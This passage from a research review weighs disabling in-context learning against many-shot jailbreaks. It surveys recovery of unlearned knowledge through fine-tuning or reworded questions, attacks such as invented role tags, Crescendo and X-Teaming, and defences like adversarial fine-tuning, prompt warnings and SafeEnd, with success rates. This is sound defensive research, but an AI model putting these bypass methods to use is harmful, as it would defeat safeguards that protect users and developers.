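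Unlearning can also impair related knowledge. *RA²* (2026) tested models on which blood cells carry oxygen, with material about biosecurity in the prompt. A model unlearned with RMU produced an unrelated sentence about people involved in accidents in 2019. The original model answered correctly, as did a version unlearned with the paper's own method, which aims to protect knowledge close to the forget set.

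### Restoring knowledge through the prompt

Shumailov and colleagues argue that users can put unlearned knowledge back through the prompt, which is also a reason to disable in-context learning. Their argument applies even to perfect unlearning. If a developer removed every use of the word "bomb" from the training data and retrained the model from scratch, a user could still describe a bomb under another name, and the model could work out a recipe from the chemistry it still knows. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers would also need to filter requests and answers.

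Disabling learning from examples would not stop a user from writing such a description, but it would help where the examples themselves supply the missing knowledge, such as a code that is easier to demonstrate than to explain. Deeb and Roger found that fine-tuning a model on some forgotten facts can bring back others. If examples in a prompt act like temporary fine-tuning, listing some forgotten facts in a prompt might do the same without access to the weights, though they did not test this. Disabling learning from examples might also block this subtler attack.

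Peng and colleagues found that their RMU models could hardly use a forgotten fact even when the prompt stated it, and in one example Gemma also failed when the prompt paraphrased the fact. This is a defect if the fact is someone's own address, but useful if it is a step in making a weapon. The protection may depend on the wording, though, since a user who renamed everything, as in the bomb example, might avoid the scrambled representations.

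### Recovery of hidden knowledge

*SoK* (2025), a survey, separates unlearning that is meant to remove knowledge from unlearning that is meant only to suppress it, and notes that permanent removal is hard to guarantee. Deeb and Roger designed a test to tell the two apart. They chose facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of major events in the 20th century. After unlearning all of them in Llama 3 8B, they fine-tuned the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others:

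recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning / accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method Deeb and Roger tried on facts from pretraining, as long as unlearning had reduced accuracy on retained knowledge by no more than 5%. The fine-tuning had not taught the model the tested facts, so they must still have been in the weights. Even when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%, fine-tuning recovered most of the unlearned facts.

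Knowledge from a later round of fine-tuning was easier to remove. For invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model, the recovery rate was below 35% with two of the three methods. Experiments on recently taught facts, such as the one by Peng and colleagues, may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it would be on something learned in pretraining, such as in-context learning.

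This test does not work for abilities. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, which is hard to divide into independent parts, and the same is true of in-context learning. If fine-tuning on one set of example-based tasks restored performance on another, the model might have either recovered a hidden ability or learned a new one. A developer could instead compare how quickly the model regains the ability with how quickly a model that never had it learns it.

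Changing the question is sometimes enough to reveal hidden knowledge. Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, and both refused all 159 in the test. The researchers then had a weaker model suggest answers and asked the models about each one, for example whether Ottawa is the capital of Canada. When the correct answer was among the suggestions, the trained models favoured it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model. This attack was not very useful in practice, because choosing the weaker model's most common suggestion worked about as well, but it shows that the trained models had not lost the facts.

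Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" that makes the model appear to have lost them. Further fine-tuning on a task that needs a hidden ability revives it within a few steps. They warn that developers can accidentally remove a safety wrapper by training the model on something that seems unrelated.

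Pruning does not prevent recovery either. When Lo and colleagues pruned DistilBERT, a small language model, its score for recognising names fell from 0.937 to 0.034 out of 1. After two passes through the training data, it was back to 0.915. The concept had moved to earlier layers, into neurons that had already represented something similar. The model was retrained on the same task it had lost, so the result shows how quickly a network can rebuild an ability when trained on it, but not whether other training would have the same effect.

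### Making removal last

Several methods are meant to make unlearning harder to reverse. RepNoise, for example, pushes the representations of unwanted text towards random noise. Deeb and Roger tried many fine-tuning settings on a model treated with RepNoise, and recovered about as much accuracy as the same fine-tuning gave the original model.

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the forget set into parts and unlearning them in stages. The developer first trains the model to unlearn part one while keeping the rest, then to unlearn parts one and two while keeping what remains, and so on. Each stage is meant to create a separate mechanism, so relearning one part should not restore all the others. This made several unlearning methods more resistant to relearning. Applying it to in-context learning would require dividing that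 ability into parts, and there is no agreed way to do that.

Suppression during pretraining seems to last longer. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models from scratch on web text, with medicine as the unwanted subject. They removed the documents most related to medicine, which made up 20% of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They measured how many tokens of medical text an attacker had to fine-tune on before the model predicted such text as well as a model trained on all the documents.

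| Method | Model with 113 million parameters | Model with about 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million |
| Removing documents, then RMU after pretraining | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Removing medical words within documents | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Removing documents, with gradient ascent during pretraining | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

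In the larger model, recovery after suppression during pretraining took about 20 times as much fine-tuning as recovery after removing documents alone, while RMU increased the amount only 1.5 times. The damage was fairly selective, with loss rising by 4.09 on medical questions and 0.59 on biology questions. But the 2.09 million tokens needed for recovery are only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion used in pretraining, so an attacker with the weights could easily do that much fine-tuning.

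This approach would be hard to apply to in-context learning. Glarou and Jaggi first removed most of the text that teaches medicine, but nobody can remove from language most of the parallel structures that teach in-context learning. Ordinary training would therefore keep teaching the ability between suppression steps. HAPAX training avoids this conflict by excluding some tokens from the loss, but it mainly weakens copying.

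Proud and Fram plan to test a different combination, making deeper changes to the weights and then restoring harmless behaviour by distillation. Distillation trains one model to imitate another, called the teacher, which in this case would be trained on filtered data. Applying this to in-context learning would require a teacher that reads text well but learns little from examples in its prompt.

Gentle unlearning can also disappear when a developer saves the model. Training usually stores each weight with high precision, while released models often use a 16-bit format called bf16. Proud and Fram explain that rounding cancels any change to a weight w that is smaller than

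2^(⌊log₂|w|⌋ − 8)

For a weight of 0.0123, the limit is about 0.00003, or 0.25% of the weight. Rounding can also cancel an attacker's changes. When the researchers fine-tuned a Perl-unlearned model very gently on eight examples, 82% of the recovered skill disappeared in the 16-bit version. Rounding removed almost none of the skill recovered by stronger fine-tuning, so it is not a defence. But a developer who measured in-context learning only in the high-precision version could overestimate how much the released model had lost.

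### Whether ordinary training would restore in-context learning

Ordinary text is full of repetition and parallel structures, so further training on it might restore in-context learning even if nobody intended this. No published study appears to have tested this possibility by disabling the ability in a finished language model, fine-tuning the model on ordinary data and measuring whether the ability returned.

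In the closest test, Şahin and colleagues reset strong induction heads in a 160-million-parameter model, which then grew three times as many as normal. But the model was still in pretraining, and induction heads are only one part of in-context learning.

Removing such heads from a model would also leave others that could learn to replace them. Singh and colleagues trained small two-layer models from scratch with only one head active in the second layer. Every head they tried could learn the task alone, though more slowly.

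Changes made after pretraining may be especially fragile. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on new material damaged skills a model had gained after pretraining, such as following instructions, but hardly changed skills from pretraining. The more a skill had improved after pretraining, the more it declined, with a correlation of about 0.9. The paper concludes that fine-tuning pulls a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. If that also applies to unlearning, later fine-tuning would tend to restore the suppressed in-context learning.

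Other evidence suggests that the effect depends on the data. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, studied a simplified attention layer that predicts a number y from inputs x, where

y = θᵀx + noise

The hidden weights θ define the task. The pretrained layer can infer θ from examples in its prompt, and with enough of them its average squared error falls to σ², the part due to noise. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned it to perform one task, θ₀, without examples. When they let the training change all the attention weights, the error with unlimited examples rose to

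σ² + θ₀ᵀΣθ₀

where Σ describes how the inputs vary. This is the error of a model that always answers zero. The layer did well on the new task without examples but could no longer benefit from any number of them. When the training changed only the value matrix, which determines what information attention passes on, the layer remained almost as good at learning from examples.

The researchers saw the same tendency in Qwen2.5 3B. Fine-tuning the whole model to answer humanities questions without examples improved its accuracy on such questions but lowered it when the model was given seven examples. They call this experiment illustrative because the theory covers only a simplified layer, but it is evidence that not all fine-tuning restores in-context learning. Training on separate questions and answers might weaken the ability further, while training on long documents, code or conversations might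 restore it.

Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning three copies of a model whose in-context learning has been disabled: one on ordinary web text, one on the same text with its parallel structures broken, and one on separate questions and answers. At regular intervals, they would run a many-shot attack at several lengths and measure accuracy on harmless tasks with and without examples. If parallel structures help restore in-context learning, the exponent of the attack curve should rise in the first copy and much less in the second.

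### When recovery matters

Most research on recovery assumes an attacker who has the weights and deliberately fine-tunes them. This assumption is right for knowledge about weapons, which the attacker wants to recover, but an attacker who can fine-tune the model has no need to restore in-context learning.

Attackers who can only send prompts would benefit if a customer or the developer accidentally restored in-context learning through further training. Against these attackers, the defence would have to survive ordinary training, but not a determined search for the training settings that best restore the ability. The developer could also repeat the many-shot tests before releasing each new version. If the weights are public, a company might fine-tune the model and offer it to users without running these tests.

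A developer can turn in-context learning back on for a trusted customer after unlearning as well as after ablation. To do so, the developer must have kept the original weights or put the changes into a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software adds to the model. The developer could use the adapter for the public and leave it out for the trusted customer. This works only while the developer controls the software, because anyone who downloads the model and the adapter separately can also leave the adapter out.

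## What else stops working without in-context learning

Before disabling in-context learning, a developer would need to know how much of a model's ordinary usefulness depends on it. Some researchers have argued that nearly all of a language model's more advanced abilities depend on it. Later evidence makes that unlikely for current models, but also suggests that disabling it carelessly could damage the model's ability to use information in its context, which most everyday tasks require.

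### The claim that most abilities depend on it

In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) studied emergent abilities, which appear in large models but not in smaller ones. According to Berti and colleagues, they tested four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did little better than random guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which a model can recall from memory, and a test of the grammar of nonsense words. The researchers concluded that the remaining abilities require in-context learning, and that instruction tuning improves general performance without giving models genuine reasoning.

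Instruction-tuned models solve many tasks without examples, but they might still be using the same ability that lets base models learn from examples in a prompt. To look for evidence of this, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, instruction-tuned 90 models based on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They gave the original base models examples in the prompt, gave the tuned models none, and compared the results. Tasks that were hard for one version tended to be hard for the other. On tasks unlike those in the tuning data, the tuned models solved only what the base models could solve with examples.

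This correlation doesn't show that both versions use the same mechanism. They share the same pretraining, so a task that pretraining covered badly would be hard for both. Ablation is a more direct test. When Crosbie and Shutova removed induction heads from Llama 3 8B, its accuracy with examples generally fell more than its zero-shot accuracy, so the zero-shot answers evidently depended less on those heads. But the ablation left much of the model's in-context learning intact.

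Models also seem to use mostly different attention heads for examples and instructions. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended the function-vector method to written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They identified the 20 heads that carried the most task information when the prompt contained an instruction, and the 20 that carried the most when it contained examples. The two lists shared only four heads in Llama 3.1 8B and seven in Llama 3.2 3B.

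That is encouraging for a defender who wants to block examples and keep instructions. But the heads on the instruction list also carried much of the task information from examples, more than the heads on the example list carried from instructions. A developer who removed only the heads specific to examples might therefore leave the model able to learn from examples through the instruction heads, while one who removed both sets might stop it from following instructions. Davidson and colleagues tested the heads by adding their outputs to a model, so their results don't show what a model could still do if the heads were removed.

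### Whether reasoning models still need examples

The models that Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested date from 2023 or earlier. Berti and colleagues question whether the finding still applies, because newer models do much better on difficult tests. For example, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Researchers can find out whether a model needs examples by comparing its results with and without them, but they can't tell from a high score which mechanisms it used.

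Examples can make reasoning models less accurate. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave five such models worked solutions to problems similar to the ones they had to solve. One solution lowered accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. The models sometimes copied steps from a problem that only looked similar. They were still learning from the examples, so a model that ignored the examples might have scored higher.

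Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4.1's score on AIME 2025 from 34% to 48% by having the model turn a worked solution into general advice and then solve a new problem without seeing the worked solution. Examples can therefore still help a strong model, and some of that benefit might be lost if the model could not work out what an example had in common with a new problem.

Other studies disagree about how much examples help. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that they gave strong models little or no improvement on mathematics problems. But in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025), the 14- and 32-billion-parameter reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 model each did best with five worked examples on five of six datasets. The choice of examples and the wording of the prompts without examples may explain some of the difference.

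Base models provide the closest comparison with the original experiment. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a new base model, the base versions of Qwen3.5-35B and Nemotron 3 Super can solve difficult problems without examples, although they may need many attempts. GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash do much worse without examples. So base models no longer always need examples to solve hard problems. Some of the components behind in-context learning may still contribute to zero-shot reasoning, but only ablating them could show this.

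### Retrieval heads

Reading the context depends partly on retrieval heads, which copy information from the prompt into the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found them by hiding a sentence, called the needle, in a long unrelated text and asking a question that the sentence answered. They counted a head as copying a token if the head attended most to that token in the needle just as the model wrote the same token. Each head then received a score:

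retrieval score = number of needle tokens the head copied / number of tokens in the needle

A head that copied nine tokens of a ten-token needle scored 0.9. In every model examined, from four families, only about 3% to 6% of heads averaged above 0.1. Chat models used largely the same retrieval heads as their base models, so later training had not moved the function elsewhere.

The researchers then switched off the heads with the highest scores. With 50 heads off, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100 at finding the needle. Switching off random heads had much less effect. One needle was the statement that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. With some retrieval heads off, a model mentioned the sandwich but left out the park. With all of them off, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge. The damaged models still wrote fluently, so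 a user might not notice that an answer didn't match the document.

Switching off retrieval heads also reduced performance on a more realistic task. Wu and colleagues asked Mistral 7B questions about news articles too recent for it to have memorised. In two ablations of these heads, the model's F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell by 9.2% and 23.1%.

A short list of retrieval heads also understates how many heads are involved in retrieval. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, identified the active heads separately for each token the model wrote. Llama 3.1 8B used about 13 at a time, but 238 of its 1,024 heads were active at some point. Switching off up to 20 of the active heads at each step reduced accuracy at finding the needle from 100% to zero. Other heads became active in their place but could not make up for the loss. A developer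 who removed a large group of heads to stop in-context learning would therefore probably remove some that the model needs for reading.

Retrieval heads resemble induction heads, since both search the text and copy from it, so removing heads by induction score could also impair reading. Function-vector heads may be a safer target, but there is evidence that they also contribute to abstract reasoning. Berti and colleagues describe a study of heads that work out abstract rules, such as that the first and third items in a sequence match. These heads' scores correlated at 0.86 with function-vector scores and only 0.11 with scores for ordinary induction heads. However, the study's tasks required models to find patterns in the prompt, so the correlation may simply reflect the need to learn from examples.

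### Step-by-step reasoning

A model that reasons in steps has to keep referring to the question and to what it has already written. Wu and colleagues found that switching off retrieval heads hardly affected Mistral 7B when it answered immediately. When it reasoned first, it did much worse, overlooking important information in the question and inventing details. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) found a similar dependence in newer Qwen and Gemma models. When the models worked through a list in their reasoning, removing certain retrieval heads made them worse at finding the next item. Removing the same number of other heads from the same layers did less damage.

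Reasoning also depends on heads outside this group. In *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let some heads in three reasoning models see only the first 16 tokens and the most recent 64. The models mostly kept reasoning until they reached the length limit when retrieval heads were restricted, and repeated themselves or gave wrong answers when the heads that mattered most for reasoning were. But restricting the least important 40% of heads lowered scores little or not at all on most tests, so a developer has some room to intervene if they choose the right heads.

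How many heads a model can lose depends heavily on which heads are removed. *Thought Anchors* (2025) removed heads that focus on particular earlier sentences in a chain of reasoning. Removing 128 of the model's 1,920 heads made no significant difference, but removing 512 lowered accuracy from 64% to 28%. Removing 512 other heads lowered it to 37%. By contrast, *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) reduced correct steps in simple logic problems to nearly zero by removing five or eight heads for each of three functions.

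Removing the wrong heads could also make a model more susceptible to its examples, a particularly bad side effect for a defence against harmful ones. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), some ablated models mixed names and quantities from an example into the question they were supposed to answer. The removed heads had apparently helped keep the example and the question separate.

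### Formats, code, tools and corrections

Most everyday tasks can involve both reading the context and learning from examples. The table gives a typical case of each.

| Use | Reading the context | Learning from examples |
|---|---|---|
| Following a format | The user asks for dates in the form year-month-day | The user pastes three finished entries and asks for a fourth |
| Working on an unfamiliar codebase | The model calls a function as its documentation describes | The model follows naming habits that nobody has written down |
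| Using tools | The model copies an order number from one tool's output into another tool | The model works out from earlier calls how a badly documented tool behaves |
| Accepting corrections | The user says to stop using bullet points | The model infers from several edits that the user prefers short sentences |

Users could replace many of the examples with instructions, but people often use an example because the rule is hard to state. Models also don't follow stated rules perfectly. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,899 tasks that depend on new information in the prompt, such as an invented legal system or an unfamiliar programming language. Depending on the model, 33% to 46% of failed answers broke an explicit instruction about format.

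*CL-bench* also helps measure how much work depends on context in general. A model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks without the supporting text, while the best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% with it. Newer models may do better, but even capable models struggled here with unfamiliar material, so they could spare little of their reading ability.

The tasks cover both columns of the table to some extent. In three of the four categories, the prompt states the knowledge, rules or procedure that the model must apply, as with software documentation. The fourth mostly requires the model to discover a pattern in data or to reason about a simulated environment. Models solved about 12% of the tasks in that category, roughly 6 percentage points less than in the others. This suggests that working out unstated rules was already one of their weaker skills. But Dou and colleagues did not disable in-context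 learning, and finding a law in experimental data is different from copying a programmer's habits, so a developer can't use their results to estimate how much worse coding or tool use would get without it.

Long everyday sessions are harder still. *CL-bench Life* (2026) uses material such as group chats and personal records, and the best of ten models solved 19.3% of its tasks. The benchmark doesn't distinguish between corrections that a user states and those that a model must infer. A user could still correct a model that had lost only the ability to learn from examples, but might have to state every preference explicitly.

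Agents may lose more, because they can improve at a job by keeping a record of earlier attempts. In a Snorkel AI test of this ability, the two highest-ranked systems, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, relied on in-context learning and scored higher than a version of GPT-5.4 with separate memory software. The ranking doesn't show whether the agents learned patterns from their earlier attempts or just looked up facts in the record. If disabling in-context learning left them able to read the record, they would lose only the ability to learn patterns from it.

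### Safety features that work through the context

Developers use the context to control models as well as to make them useful. A system prompt can forbid certain actions, and an agent usually receives its goal there too. Both are written instructions, so they should keep working in a model that can still follow written instructions but can't learn from examples. Only safeguards that rely on examples, such as demonstrations of refusal, would stop working.

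Damage to reading would be a more serious problem, because the model might miss the rules themselves. Even an intact model can do this, as one *CL-bench* task shows. The system prompt told the model to refuse unsafe requests for drone flights and offer a safe alternative using only documented functions. A user asked it to urgently deliver hazardous material using an invented function that would bypass the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro refused to use that function, but its alternative left out the documented, required request for airspace clearance. If a developer weakened the heads that find such details, the model could make this mistake more often.

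An agent that could no longer find its goal in a long context might also drift from it without any hostile examples, so the defence could cause the problem it was meant to prevent. This risk is not limited to removing attention heads, since some unlearning methods have damaged models' use of facts in the prompt.

Developers also correct deployed models through the context because it is faster than retraining. If a new kind of misuse appears, they can add a rule or a few examples to the system prompt the same day. Without in-context learning, they would have to express every correction as a rule. A trial of the defence should check whether the model still obeys system prompts, keeps to its goal in long sessions and accepts corrections, because a model that resisted harmful examples but ignored its operator would not be safer overall.

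### Where the price might be acceptable

A fixed classifier, such as one that sorts posts into acceptable and abusive, has little need for in-context learning because its developer can train it on labelled posts instead of putting examples in the prompt. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that a tuned Llama 2 13B did best on tasks from its training data, less well on related tasks and worst on unfamiliar ones. Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-2 models with weakened in-context learning could still be fine-tuned on tasks about as well as the control models.

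Disabling in-context learning might make a classifier that moderates posts more reliable. An attacker could write a post containing dozens of insults, each labelled "acceptable", hoping the model would continue the pattern. A classifier that could not learn from examples should not be affected by those labels. The main drawback is that when the rules changed, the developer would have to retrain the model instead of editing its prompt.

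How much a public question-answering service would lose depends on where its answers come from. Mistral 7B barely depended on retrieval heads when it answered immediately from memory, so a service that answered simple factual questions this way might lose little. But a service that searches documents or reasons about difficult questions would need the abilities that losing those heads damaged most.

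The results also vary between models. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* reports that removing the heads for one reasoning function had only a small effect on general knowledge questions in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, but a larger one in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B. A developer would have to measure the loss of ability in each model, even if the models were used for the same service.

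Many narrow services could also protect themselves more simply by limiting prompt length. A classifier for short posts doesn't need room for hundreds of examples. Disabling in-context learning makes more sense for a service that must accept long documents from strangers but has no use for examples, such as one that answers questions about contracts. That service would also depend heavily on retrieving information from those documents, so its developer would need a method that removed learning from examples but left the retrieval heads working.

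## Trials of defences that leave in-context learning in place

Disabling in-context learning would be justified only if defences with fewer drawbacks failed. Researchers have tried several of these on many-shot attacks or similar manipulation, so the evidence about them is more direct than the evidence about disabling in-context learning. Some retrain the model to resist harmful examples, while others add text to the prompt or check the conversation from outside the model.

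### Training on short attacks

Anil and colleagues built a training set of harmless lists of examples and many-shot attacks with up to ten examples, pairing each prompt with a harmless answer to its final request. They trained a model on this set with supervised learning, then tested it on attacks with up to 30 examples. The training raised the attack curve's intercept, making harmful answers less likely at the start of the curve, but left its exponent almost unchanged, so added examples still made harmful answers more likely about as fast as before.

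Reinforcement learning gave the same result. The researchers took a smaller version of Claude 2.0 that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning, and replaced the usual harmful requests in its training data with attacks of up to ten examples. Another model scored the answers and penalised harmful ones. The intercept rose and the exponent did not fall. The result did not change qualitatively when these attacks made up as much as half of the training prompts.

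After the supervised training, adding more examples of good behaviour to the prompt no longer made good answers more likely, but adding more harmful examples still made harmful answers more likely. The good examples probably stopped having an effect because the model had already learned in training to give those answers, not because it had lost the ability to learn from such examples. A flat curve on harmless examples is therefore not enough to show that a developer has disabled in-context learning.

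Anil and colleagues think a higher intercept might be enough to protect a model with a limited context window. They don't rule out that a different kind of fine-tuning could lower the exponent, but they expect it would be difficult to do this without harming the model in other ways.

### Training on longer attacks with invented tags

Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result with Llama 3.1 8B, using fine-tuning combined with tag stripping. Chat models rely on role tags, special markers that show whether the user or the assistant is speaking. A company that runs the model itself can strip these tags from anything a user sends, so an attacker has to invent substitutes, such as the word "Assistant" in brackets.

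The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 training examples. Each attack among them contained 8 to 65 examples of an assistant insulting users, or 8 to 49 of it answering harmful questions. Half the attacks used the real role tags and half used invented ones. Every attack ended with the assistant refusing or replying politely, and the training rewarded only that last reply. The set also included ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles to preserve in-context learning.

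Two AI judges then decided whether the model's answers were appropriate. The table shows their average verdict for attacks with 48 examples, or 28 for the third set of harmful requests. The first harmful set and the insults came from the same sources as the training data, and the other two sets were new.

| Test set | Original model | Tags stripped | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests 1 | 55% | 99% | 98% | 97.5% |
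| Harmful requests 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests 3 | 78.5% | 100% | 96% | 99.5% |
| Insults | 3.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Tag stripping alone stopped nearly all the attacks that asked for harmful information, but most of the insult attacks still worked. Fine-tuning stopped almost all the attacks, including those built from the two new sets.

Ackerman and Panickssery also measured the slope of the logarithm of the harmful answer's negative log-likelihood (NLL) with each doubling of the number of examples. A negative slope means that more examples help the attacker, so the slopes matter more for the comparison with disabling in-context learning. With the tags stripped, fine-tuning changed the slope for insults from −0.013 to +0.005, and the slopes for the second and third harmful sets also became slightly positive. On the first harmful set, the slope rose from −0.022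 to −0.013 but stayed negative. Fine-tuning therefore removed the attacker's benefit from extra examples on three of the four sets and reduced it on the other.

The fine-tuned model could still learn from harmless examples. In one test, each example paired a string of 16 ones and zeros with 16 labels of "even" or "odd", and the prompt gave no instructions. The fine-tuned model did essentially as well as the original with up to 64 examples. It also refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous than the original did. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, did not change significantly (7.73 out of 10, compared with 7.85 for the original).

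In long, friendly conversations, judges who saw both models' replies preferred the original's 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18% to 23%. When they saw the replies one at a time, they found them equally appropriate. The researchers attributed the preference to style, because the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists.

These results are evidence that a model can lose its susceptibility to harmful examples without also losing in-context learning. One small model lost most of its susceptibility and kept its in-context learning, at least with up to 48 examples. However, a task about ones and zeros is very different from copying a programmer's habits or a company's house style, so some everyday uses of examples might have suffered without the test showing it.

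Ackerman and Panickssery also tried training the model to predict the invented assistant's bad replies. This flattened the slopes very effectively, and the model's own answers still looked good, but they abandoned the method because the model might have been learning the bad behaviour.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Ackerman and Panickssery credit their success mainly to the invented tags in the training data. They report that without these tags, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. Varied tags may have forced the model to recognise the attack by what the examples had in common instead of by its format.

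The length of the training attacks may matter just as much. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, so their model had to generalise to longer attacks than it had seen. Ackerman and Panickssery tested only lengths covered in training. Their model may have learned to resist only attacks of familiar lengths, so the slope could turn downwards again beyond 65 examples.

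Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge this possibility, but say they could not test longer attacks because Llama's context window holds 8,192 tokens. They project that attacks from the first harmful set would begin to work on the fine-tuned model at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. Other researchers have run Llama 3.1 8B on much longer prompts, including some near the 128,000-token limit in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, so the projection could be tested on the same model.

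The two teams also disagree about tag stripping. Anil and colleagues found that changing the tags seemed to make the attack more effective, perhaps because the model's safety training had not covered the new format. They also found that the model's internal representations of substitute tags came to resemble those of the real tags over many examples. A capable model can apparently work out from the examples what an invented tag means. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that being too weak to do this partly protected Llama 3.1 8B, and they expect tag stripping to help less in larger models.

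Researchers could separate these explanations by fine-tuning several copies each of a small model and a large one. Some copies would train on short attacks and others on long ones, with and without invented tags. The researchers would then measure NLL on attacks with hundreds or thousands of examples. If only the length of the training attacks mattered, NLL would start to fall just past the longest attack in each copy's training data. If variety mattered more, NLL would stay flat well beyond that point for copies trained on short attacks with many kinds of tag.

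### Warnings and refusal examples

Adding text to the prompt takes less compute than retraining. Anil and colleagues tested two versions of this defence on an attack with 205 examples, using requests about deception. Putting examples of an assistant refusing harmful questions before the attack reduced its success rate only from 61% to 54%. Putting a written warning about jailbreaks before and after the attack reduced it to 2%. The pattern was similar for shorter attacks.

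A few examples of refusal may have little effect against 205 examples of compliance. The warning should still work in a model that can't learn from examples, so a developer could use it and also disable in-context learning.

The 2% figure comes from one category of request, and the researchers did not test whether the warning made the model refuse harmless requests. They also did not fit a curve to the success rate, so it is unclear whether the warning lowered the exponent or only made the first harmful answer much less likely.

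### One refusal at the end of the prompt

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues, whose theory treats harmful examples as temporary fine-tuning, proposed a defence called SafeEnd. After the user's request, the company running the model adds one example in which someone asks for something harmful and the assistant refuses. The example is the same for every user and model.

The table shows the attack success rate on HarmBench requests without and with SafeEnd. PANDAS is a stronger version of the many-shot attack. Crescendo leads the conversation towards a harmful subject in small steps, and X-Teaming uses AI agents that adapt the attack over several turns.

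| Model | Many-shot | PANDAS | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% → 4.2% | 68.0% → 4.5% | 77.0% → 0% | 60.0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% → 3.5% | 44.0% → 3.8% | 48.8% → 0% | 42.0% → 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% → 4.5% | 10.5% → 4.7% | 46.0% → 0% | 89.3% → 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% → 4.2% | 10.8% → 4.5% | 57.0% → 0% | 36.4% → 0% |

The paper labels these as results for 32 examples, but elsewhere it reports 22.0% for undefended Qwen at 32 examples and a maximum of 39.5% between 32 and 256. The many-shot column may therefore show each model's worst case. With SafeEnd, the attack success rate stayed at about 4% or less at every length up to 256 examples. As with the warning, the main results don't show whether the exponent fell.

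SafeEnd had little effect on ordinary use. With it, Llama refused 9.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from 9.0%, and Qwen refused 3.2% of those in OKTest, a similar test, up from 1.6%. The next table shows scores without and with SafeEnd on mathematics problems (GSM8K), PhD-level science questions (GPQA) and two tests of using long documents (Loong and LongBench v2).

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
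|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 → 77.8 | 89.8 → 89.5 | 93.8 → 93.6 | 92.5 → 92.3 |
| GPQA | 29.5 → 29.0 | 42.0 → 41.6 | 63.5 → 63.2 | 62.8 → 62.5 |
| Loong | 28.4 → 28.0 | 31.4 → 31.0 | 56.0 → 55.8 | 57.5 → 57.0 |
| LongBench v2 | 27.0 → 26.8 | 30.0 → 29.8 | 54.2 → 53.9 | 63.3 → 62.6 |

None of these tests measures how well the model learns from a list of harmless examples, the ability that an extra example at the end seems most likely to disturb.

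Chen and colleagues also compared SafeEnd with MTSA and MUSE, which fine-tune a model on attacks that unfold over several turns. MTSA and MUSE reduced the success rate of many-shot attacks on Llama to 28.0% and 25.0% respectively, so this general safety training protected much less well than SafeEnd. MUSE also raised Llama's refusal rate on XSTest to 28.0%.

The refusal's position mattered a great deal. On Llama, the many-shot attack succeeded 58.0% of the time with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. Even ten refusal examples, inserted by an older method, reduced success only to 55.0%. These results fit the weak effect that Anil and colleagues saw when they put refusals before the attack, and suggest that their warning may have worked partly because some of it came at the end.

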